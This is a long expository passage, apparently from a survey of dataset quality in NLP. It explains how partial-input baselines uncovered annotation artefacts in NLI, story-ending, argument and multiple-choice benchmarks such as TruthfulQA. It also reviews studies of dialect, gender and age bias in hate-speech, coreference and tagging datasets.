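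A classifier should not be able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, since "The man is asleep" is true of some photographs and false of others. A classifier that learned nothing could do no better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. On SNLI, fastText got 67.0% of the test items right, while the majority baseline got 34.3%. On MultiNLI, fastText got 53.9% on items from the same sources as the training data and 52.3% on items from other sources, while the majority baseline got about 35% on both. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

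A model trained on only part of each item is called a partial-input baseline. In NLI, it is usually a hypothesis-only baseline. If the model beats the majority baseline, the part it was trained on contains information about the label. Researchers still use this method. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains the language model ELECTRA on hypotheses alone.

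### Telltale words and lengths

To find out which words gave away the labels, Gururangan and colleagues calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 90,000 hypotheses, 30,000 with each label. The word "nobody" appears in 3,000 of them, and 2,700 of those are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 0.03, p(word) is 0.033 and p(label) is 0.333. Dividing the first by the product of the other two gives a ratio of 2.7, so the word occurs in contradictions 2.7 times as often as it would by chance. Its PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.99. A word with no connection to the label has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0.

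PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that appears only twice, both times in contradictions, would have a PMI of 1.10, higher than that of "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word with every label. The rare word then has 102 of its 302 occurrences in contradictions, about a third, and its PMI falls almost to 0, while that of "nobody" falls only to 0.93.

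The words with the highest PMI suggest how the workers went about the job:

- **Entailment:** "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are general terms that are safely true if the caption mentions a dog, a guitar or a beach. "At least" does the same for exact numbers.
- **Neutral:** "tall", "sad" and "favorite" add a detail that the caption leaves open. "Because" adds a motive.
- **Contradiction:** "nobody" and "no" deny what the caption states, and "sleeping" rules out most activities. "Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs show dogs.

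The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the one that might be true. Workers who imitated the true sentence would write "animals" and "outdoors", and those who imitated the other would add a purpose, such as catching a stick.

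The length of a hypothesis also correlated with its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Every word came from the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

None of the words is very common, so the classifier's 67% must come from many clues together. In *DATALAB*, Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022) later applied PMI automatically to features such as sentence length. They found the length pattern again, along with more than ten other possible artefacts in SNLI and SST2, a popular dataset for classifying the sentiment of sentences. These are only correlations, and some may be harmless.

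### Scores on the easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much the artefacts helped full NLI systems, which read both sentences. They called a test item "easy" if fastText labelled it correctly from the hypothesis and "hard" if it did not. They retrained three of the best systems of the time on the original training data and scored them on each group. The MultiNLI figures below are for items from the same sources as the training data.

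| System | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the systems relied heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The drop of more than 20 points is consistent with that, but some of it may have occurred because items that one classifier gets wrong are harder in general, for example because their labels are doubtful. The systems must also have made some use of the premises, because a system that guessed exactly as fastText does would have got every hard item wrong.

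### Ten NLI datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a different classifier. It clearly beat the majority baseline on six of them. On the other four it simply gave the commonest label every time. These are the six:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
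|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development data) | Written by crowdworkers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates applied to an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Generated by computer | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request had by far the largest relative gains. They were also the largest of the ten and, as Poliak and colleagues note, popular with researchers at the time. They had artefacts despite their popularity, though this doesn't show that popular datasets are worse in general. The features that made them attractive, above all their size, came from the same cheap procedure that produced the artefacts.

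The clues differed between datasets. FN+ replaces a word in a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, and a bad replacement often produces nonsense such as "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues read samples of the hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed. The classifier could therefore have succeeded by detecting bad grammar.

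In SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier did better than the best published system, which scored 80.6%. Many SPR hypotheses are about whether something was conscious, and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". It had learned that experts are conscious and campaigns are not, which is a fact about the world. Poliak and colleagues do not regard this as an error in the same sense as learning to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't show that a dataset has an artefact unless someone also checks what the classifier learned.

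On SNLI, the best published accuracy had risen from 78.2% at the dataset's release to 89.3% by the time of this study. Poliak and colleagues mention that a 2017 paper had already raised concerns about the hypotheses and that an unpublished student project had found the same weakness. In 2018, Masatoshi Tsuchiya also published a hypothesis-only result. The test required few resources and had been possible since 2015, so a lack of tools does not explain the delay. For MultiNLI, available since 2017, the delay was only about a year.

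Testing a system on a second dataset does not necessarily remove the advantage that artefacts give it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and also tested it on other datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random item with a certain label than to a random item without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model's AUC was 0.85 on SNLI, 0.51 on JOCI, and about 0.63 on both MultiNLI and SICK, although SICK was made by a different method. Good results on both SNLI and MultiNLI therefore do not rule out that a method works by exploiting artefacts the two datasets share.

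### Story endings written to be wrong

The Story Cloze test, released in 2016, was meant to measure common sense. A system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a colleague, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he likes her. In the right ending, she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one, he "was happy about being rejected".

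As a precaution, the makers had the same worker write both endings to a story, so that a system could not use differences between writers to pick the right one. They also tried nine baselines, some based on surface features of the text, and all nine scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. For about a year no published system scored above 60%, which made the test look difficult.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories, using the length of each ending and short sequences of words and characters. It classified single endings as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. When choosing between the two endings to a story, it was right 72.4% of the time, 2.3 percentage points below the previous best system. Combined with a language model that used the stories, it reached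 75.2%, a new record.

Workers evidently wrote differently when asked to write a wrong ending. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter and had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Having one person write both endings could not prevent this, because the difference came from the instruction.

The nine baselines may have failed to reveal the problem because of how the data were split. The official training data consisted of complete stories with no wrong endings, so a system trained on them could not learn what wrong endings look like. Schwartz and colleagues trained on most of the development data, which had both right and wrong endings.

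### Arguments and the word "not"

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a dataset of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that could connect the reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

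In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained the language model BERT on this dataset 20 times. Its best run got 77% of the test items right, three points below people with no training in the task. This surprised them, since the items require background knowledge that the dataset does not supply. When they removed the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still got 71%.

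The word "not" was the strongest single clue. It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those items. Many other common words and word pairs were weaker clues.

Because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, Niven and Kao could cancel out these clues. They added a copy of every test item, with the claim negated and the right and wrong answers swapped. Each warrant was then right once and wrong once, so a system that used only the warrants would score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% on this test and never got above 53%. This is much stronger evidence than a hypothesis-only score, because the model had the full argument and still failed once the clues were removed.

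The dataset's makers had come close to finding this. Two years earlier they had added reversed items to the training data, which removed the clues from it, and their models then did no better than guessing. They took this result as a sign that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". According to Niven and Kao, they also suggested that the similar items might have been too difficult for their simple models.

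### Multiple-choice tests with the question hidden

Developers often evaluate large language models with multiple-choice questions. A partial-input baseline for these questions gives the model only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on three popular benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). The models had seen a few examples but had no further training. They beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 chose the right option 58.5% of the time, 33 percentage points above the majority baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which option was right.

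The models might instead have memorised the tests during training. To check, Balepur and colleagues showed them the question with four blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times. A model that remembered "the answer is C" could still have answered correctly, but the models hardly ever beat the baseline. This makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out every form.

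Training a model reveals more clues to the correct answer in the options than prompting it does. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the options alone and tested it on unseen items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Without training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and its makers used a language model to write the extra wrong answers.

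### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a benchmark for testing whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its authors wrote the 817 questions and the answers themselves, then asked two outside researchers to check samples. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports results suggesting that the researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the answers. They checked whether the answers were correct, but not whether someone could guess them without the question.

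*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory choose the right answer to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. One rule is to discard options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. Another is to choose the odd one out. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and the options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana and the loss of innocence in children. The first rule discards smoking weed and smoking marijuana because they mean the same thing, and the second picks the loss of innocence because it is the only option not about drugs. A working version of the rules, which used a language model to compare the options, got about two thirds of the questions right.

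The benchmark's creators responded at once with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, which they had tried to match in length and format. They also argued that the old scores were probably valid. Capable models that used the extra options as clues should have done better on the old version, they reasoned, but nearly all did better on the new one. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets half the questions right with two options and far fewer with five or six.

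The new version had artefacts too. Within about six months, Chandak and colleagues reported that their options-only classifier got 83% of its questions right. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a much simpler classifier to find out why. It received only six numbers about each answer, such as its word count, how many negations it contained and how much hedging it contained. Its accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, and fell to 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, the negation count helps because 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference comes from the subject, since "No" is often the right response to a question about a misconception. But a model that tended to answer "No" would still look more truthful than it was.

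Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. SNLI had an AUC of 0.59 and MultiNLI 0.64, so their artefacts were detectable even with these crude measures. BoolQ and PIQA were close to 0.5. The worst was HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, with an AUC of 0.97. Its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA.

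Later users of a dataset may not account for a flaw even after it has been published. *TriEval* (June 2026) tested models on 60 TruthfulQA questions and called the benchmark "one of the most reliable benchmarks for factual accuracy in language models". The example question in the paper has four options, although TruthfulQA's creators had recommended using two a year and a half earlier.

### Data written by language models

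Language models now write some of the data that crowdworkers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this removes the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. It predicted 72% of the labels correctly on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the three new datasets.

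The models' word choices were more uniform than the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses with the word "swimming" were contradictions. Llama used "Someone", a word from the example in the instructions, in 4,092 neutral hypotheses and in almost no others. A classifier given only the ten most informative words in a dataset labelled more than 60% of examples correctly on each of the new datasets, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

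The labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. A team that judged the data only by label accuracy would have preferred GPT-4's version, although its labels were far easier to predict from the hypotheses alone. The experiment used unfiltered output from models that are now old, and the generated datasets are not widely used benchmarks, so the figures may not apply to newer or more carefully produced data.

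When GPT-4 was given the same task as SNLI's writers, its hypotheses also contained some of the same artefacts, and more often. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself.

### Whether models that see the whole item use the artefacts

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from these results. A hypothesis-only classifier isn't given the premise, so it has to rely on clues in the hypothesis. A model trained on both sentences might learn to compare them, even though the same clues are available.

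To test whether models relied on the hypothesis alone, researchers took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premises so that a different label became right. In one item, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise had the girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still wrongly label the pair a contradiction.

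RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary SNLI data, labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items correctly. Its accuracy was highest on items changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and lowest on those changed from neutral to entailment (42%). Results on 300 items from a related task were similar. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but not proof that they are. The experiment supports this for RoBERTa on SNLI. It does not show that the older systems in the 2018 study used the premises as well as RoBERTa did, and the 42% suggests that even RoBERTa did not always use them well.

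Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test and extended it to ten datasets. They replaced one part of an item, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen item. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They found that models use the clues in a dataset only some of the time, depending mainly on the data. As GPT-3 received more worked examples, its accuracy rose, but it changed its answer less often when it should have.

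Models that answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone may not always be using a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of models that had to answer without seeing the question. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or inferred the missing question. When they guessed a question and got the ARC answer right, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they got the answer wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed three standard checks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, also separates shortcuts from other ways of succeeding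 without the question. Models scored slightly lower on the items it flagged for shortcuts than on the rest, so the shortcuts apparently did not raise their scores.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), however, found that some large models exploit information in the answer options even when they have the complete question. It compared 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than when they had to write their own answers.

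Srikanth and Rudinger's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that a particular model ignores the premises. Step 5 still fails, because it is about the dataset. If a system can correctly label two thirds of SNLI's test items without the premises, a high score on SNLI does not show that a model compared the premise and hypothesis, even if it did. Srikanth and Rudinger needed new items outside SNLI to find out whether RoBERTa had compared them.

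## Demographic bias found in widely used datasets

Annotation artefacts mislead researchers about how well systems do a task. Demographic bias can also harm people who have never heard of the dataset, for example if a social network uses a system trained on it to delete posts.

### Labels for African American English

Much of the research on detecting abusive language relies on labelled tweets. The Davidson dataset (2017) has about 25,000 tweets with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither". The Founta dataset (2018) has about 100,000, with the labels "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "normal". Crowdworkers labelled the tweets in both datasets.

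In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether these labels depended on dialect. Some words that sound rude in other varieties of English are harmless in African American English (AAE), a variety common among African Americans. Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic comments, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

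Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE from its words, using an existing statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data about those places. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. To check whether any single word produced these results, they recalculated the correlations repeatedly, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. All the correlations held except the one with "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a form of the n-word common in AAE.

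A correlation doesn't show that annotators made mistakes, since the AAE tweets in these datasets may really have been more offensive than the others. Sap and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on AAE tweets and on "white-aligned" tweets, whose words the statistical model associates with white Americans. The last column shows how often the classifier marked a tweet as offensive (Davidson) or abusive (Founta) when the annotators had not.

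| Training data | Tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly marked offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| Davidson | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Founta | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, yet it wrongly marked AAE tweets as offensive five times as often. This is probably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets "offensive", so a classifier that nearly always gave that label was usually right. An author who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the system worked better for speakers of AAE. The table may understate the problem, because its figures are based on treating the annotators' labels as correct. If an annotator and the classifier both wrongly labelled a harmless tweet as offensive, the classifier's label was counted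 as correct.

The classifiers also scored the two groups' tweets differently on tweets from outside the datasets. In one test, Sap and colleagues used tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, which avoids guessing it from their words. The Davidson classifier gave African American authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. The gap was wider (38.7% against 18.5%) in a different collection of tweets, which they sorted by dialect. For both comparisons, Sap and colleagues explicitly assume, without testing it, that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

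### Telling annotators the likely dialect

If annotators mislabel AAE because they don't recognise it, telling them about the dialect should change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group rated every tweet on whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

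| What workers saw | AAE tweets rated offensive to anyone | AAE tweets rated offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone. Only race had a statistically significant effect on ratings of offensiveness to the worker.

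This is the most direct evidence that the labels depended on what annotators knew about the writer, since the tweets were the same in all three groups. But the instructions named a dialect and also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers expected. Sap and colleagues mention that people may also adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the results might differ with a different mix of workers.

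The experiment also raises the question of whose reaction a label should record. A worker who thinks a tweet could offend somebody is not necessarily wrong, even if its author and readers would find it harmless. Dataset makers have to decide whose reaction counts, and a short instruction such as "mark the offensive tweets" leaves that decision to the annotators.

### The same test on five datasets

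Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets, including one that Davidson had helped build two years earlier. They applied each classifier to tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE ("black-aligned" tweets) and to white-aligned tweets, using the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues to identify the two groups. The figures below are averages over 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

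| Training data | Annotators | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The dataset's makers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | The dataset's makers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

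The Davidson dataset produced the largest gap. The dataset labeled by activists, whom its maker had recruited as experts on the subject, also produced one. Only the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset went significantly the other way, with the classifier giving it to 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones. Most of the racist tweets in that dataset are anti-Muslim, so its classifier had few examples of other kinds of racism to learn from.

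Part of the gap comes from vocabulary. A form of the n-word that African Americans often use innocuously appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only tweets that contained this word. The Davidson classifier labelled 41.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones as offensive, a much smaller relative gap than before. For hate speech, the gap reversed, with 57.8% of black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones given that label. In tweets containing a common sexist insult, most gaps also narrowed, but the Founta classifier's gap for hate speech widened, with 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones labelled as such.

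Comparing tweets that share a word removes only some of the differences between the groups. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out real differences in how often the two sets of tweets were abusive. The dialect model may also have relied on some of the same words as the annotators, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers didn't know the tweeters' actual race and had no reliable labels for the tweets they tested. In the other study, the results on survey participants partly answer the objection about race, and the experiment with annotators partly answers the one about labels. Together the two studies make a strong case that these datasets disadvantage speakers of AAE, but they don't show by how much.

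Davidson and colleagues still consider the datasets valuable for research but warn against using them to take action against users. A follow-up, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020), examined the topics of tweets in the Founta dataset and found two that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with AAE.

### How the makers chose the tweets

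Some of the bias came from how tweets were collected, before anyone labelled them. The makers of the Founta dataset estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. A random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain only a few dozen abusive ones. To find more, dataset makers usually search for words that often occur in abuse.

The search terms used to collect a dataset can change which groups appear in it. The Davidson dataset began with thousands of terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. According to Davidson and colleagues, the dataset ended up with too much African American English (AAE) because some of the terms associated with AAE were much more common on Twitter than the other terms.

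Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, studied the effects of sampling on six datasets, focusing on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, by far the most frequently used in the field at the time. Waseem and Hovy had searched for tweets using 17 terms, and many of the results were arguments about whether women should be football commentators. As a result, "football", "announcer" and "commentator" occurred almost exclusively in tweets labelled as abusive. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it marked 70% as abusive, though they judged that no more than 5% were.

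One account posted 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, and two accounts posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well by learning the writing style of these three accounts. Two research teams proposed using information about a tweet's author to detect abuse, and both tested the idea only on this dataset.

Wiegand and colleagues measured the effect using F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that get flagged. A classifier trained and tested on the Waseem and Hovy dataset had an F1 of 80.5. Removing 25 words with no real connection to abuse, such as "football", lowered it to 74.7. Testing the full classifier on the five other datasets gave scores between 53.0 and 61.7.

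Much of this is general selection bias, since football is not a demographic group. In two less popular datasets, however, the same sampling method linked abuse to particular groups. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" in one dataset were in abusive posts. In the other, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid were strongly correlated with abuse. A system trained on these datasets might flag a post just because it mentioned a Jewish person or somebody called Nahid.

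Wiegand and colleagues could trace the problems in the Waseem and Hovy dataset because its makers had documented their work unusually well. They noticed that many researchers who used the dataset did not know how it had been made. The information about the football tweets was public, but in an ordinary experiment the training and test data come from the same dataset, so a system scores better if it learns to associate football with abuse.

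### Men and women in OntoNotes

A dataset can have correct labels and still contain far more text about one group than another. Researchers commonly use the OntoNotes 5.0 corpus for coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The carpenter phoned the hairdresser and asked her to wait", a system should link "her" to the hairdresser. Two well-known competitions, in 2011 and 2012, used OntoNotes as their dataset.

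Six years later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, counted the men and women in the corpus. More than 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun, such as "he" or "she", were male. Mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Both patterns held across the different kinds of text in the corpus.

Zhao and colleagues wrote WinoBias, a dataset of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, to test whether systems behaved differently for men and women. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. The sentences come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender. In one pair, about a carpenter and a hairdresser, the pronoun refers to the hairdresser whether it is "her" or "him". But 92% of American hairdressers were women, so a system that relies on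 stereotypes is more likely to get the version with "him" wrong.

They tested three systems: one with hand-written rules, one that learned from hand-designed features of the text, and one neural network. All three did better on the sentences that fitted the stereotype, by an average of 21.1 F1 points. On the harder type of sentence, the neural network, which was the best published system at the time, scored 76.0 for the stereotypical versions and 49.4 for the others.

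OntoNotes was not the only cause. The rule-based system does not learn from training data, yet it had the largest gap of the three. The systems also relied on biased outside resources, such as word representations and lists of how often a noun appears with "he" or "she" on the web. To separate these causes, Zhao and colleagues made a second copy of OntoNotes with the genders swapped. They replaced names with codes so that "John" would not give away the original gender. With the names replaced but no other change, the neural network's gap on the harder sentences was 21.3 points. Training on both copies reduced it to 5.9. Also replacing the word representations with less biased ones reduced it to 1.1.

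They also used the swapped copy to check for bias on ordinary text. On the OntoNotes development set, the neural network scored 66.4 on the original texts and 65.9 on the gender-swapped versions, while the feature-based system fell from 61.3 to 60.3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems often do not use gender when a text has enough other clues, and rely on stereotypes when those clues are weak. A researcher who used only OntoNotes would have seen little sign of bias, even after swapping every gender.

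Another 2018 study, also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), had similar results. It tested systems on the Winogender schemas, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Changing a male pronoun to a female one changed a rule-based system's answer in 68% of cases, a statistical system's in 28% and a neural system's in 13%. Crowdworkers had confirmed that the pronoun's gender should make no difference.

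The study also shows how a skew can grow from one stage to the next. In the United States, 38.5% of managers were women. In a list of noun genders that the organisers of the two competitions distributed, only about 5% of the mentions of "manager" were female. The three systems never linked a female pronoun to a manager. A coreference system always has to choose one answer, so it can turn a strong tendency in the data into an absolute rule.

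*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports that adding gender-swapped data and less biased word representations cut another system's gap on WinoBias from 29 points to 2.1. *WinoPron* (2024) revises the Winogender schemas, partly because they treat different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "she" and "her", as equivalent. OntoNotes stayed in use. Two years after the results on gender, *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of dataset practices, described it as "commonly used". By contrast, the survey reports that audits of two popular image collections led to the removal of a large part of ImageNet and the withdrawal of TinyImages.

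### Age and gender in newspaper text

Part-of-speech taggers trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles may be biased by both age and gender. In *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) suspected that these taggers would work better for older people, because the newspaper's average reader was 55 and the articles were more than 20 years old. They also tested German taggers trained on the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, whose average reader was 47.

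In both languages, the taggers worked better on older people's writing. The study controlled for the writers' gender and region, so neither explains the result. Differences in vocabulary did not fully explain it, which suggests that the generations also put sentences together differently. Many other programs use tagging as a first step, so a small loss of accuracy for younger writers could affect those programs too.

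The evidence on gender is much weaker. In *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck* (2019), Garimella, Banea and colleagues labelled each article in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus with its author's gender. They then trained taggers and dependency parsers (programs that work out the grammatical relations between words) on articles by men, by women and by both. Models trained on men's writing did best on men's writing, while models trained on a balanced mixture did better on women's. This appeared to show that a corpus written mostly by men produces worse tools for women.

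Five years later, Go and Falenska, in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, reran all the parsing experiments and could not reproduce the results. The pattern did not appear in another corpus or with another kind of parser either. They found that the original study had accidentally introduced differences between the men's and women's sentences while preparing the data. Their criticism concerns parsing, so it doesn't directly affect the results on tagging.

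An audit can therefore miss a bias or report one that doesn't exist. An author who cites the 2019 study as proof that the corpus disadvantages women is relying on a result that failed to replicate. These studies reveal no such problem with the finding about age, which concerns the same newspaper.

### Stereotypes in SNLI's hypotheses

SNLI's workers could not see the photographs, so a worker who read "A woman is standing in a kitchen" had to invent something that might be true of her. An easy way to do this was to write what people usually assume, for example that she was cooking for her children.

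Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, argued that this procedure made SNLI prone to amplifying stereotypes. They used pointwise mutual information to find words that occurred unusually often with terms for particular groups, and they gave example sentences. Researchers later used the same measure to find words that gave away the labels. The paper appeared in April 2017, almost two years after SNLI was released and about a year before the hypothesis-only results.

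The Flickr30k captions may have added their own stereotypes to SNLI. Emiel van Miltenburg published a study of stereotyping in Flickr30k in 2016. Better instructions to SNLI's workers could not have prevented stereotypes in captions that already existed.

Word counts reveal stereotyped associations in the SNLI hypotheses, but they don't measure how those associations affect a system trained on the dataset. A system might learn to associate women in kitchens with cooking and then wrongly conclude that a particular woman in a kitchen is cooking. To find out, researchers would have to test it on sentences that differ only in the person's gender, as the coreference studies did.

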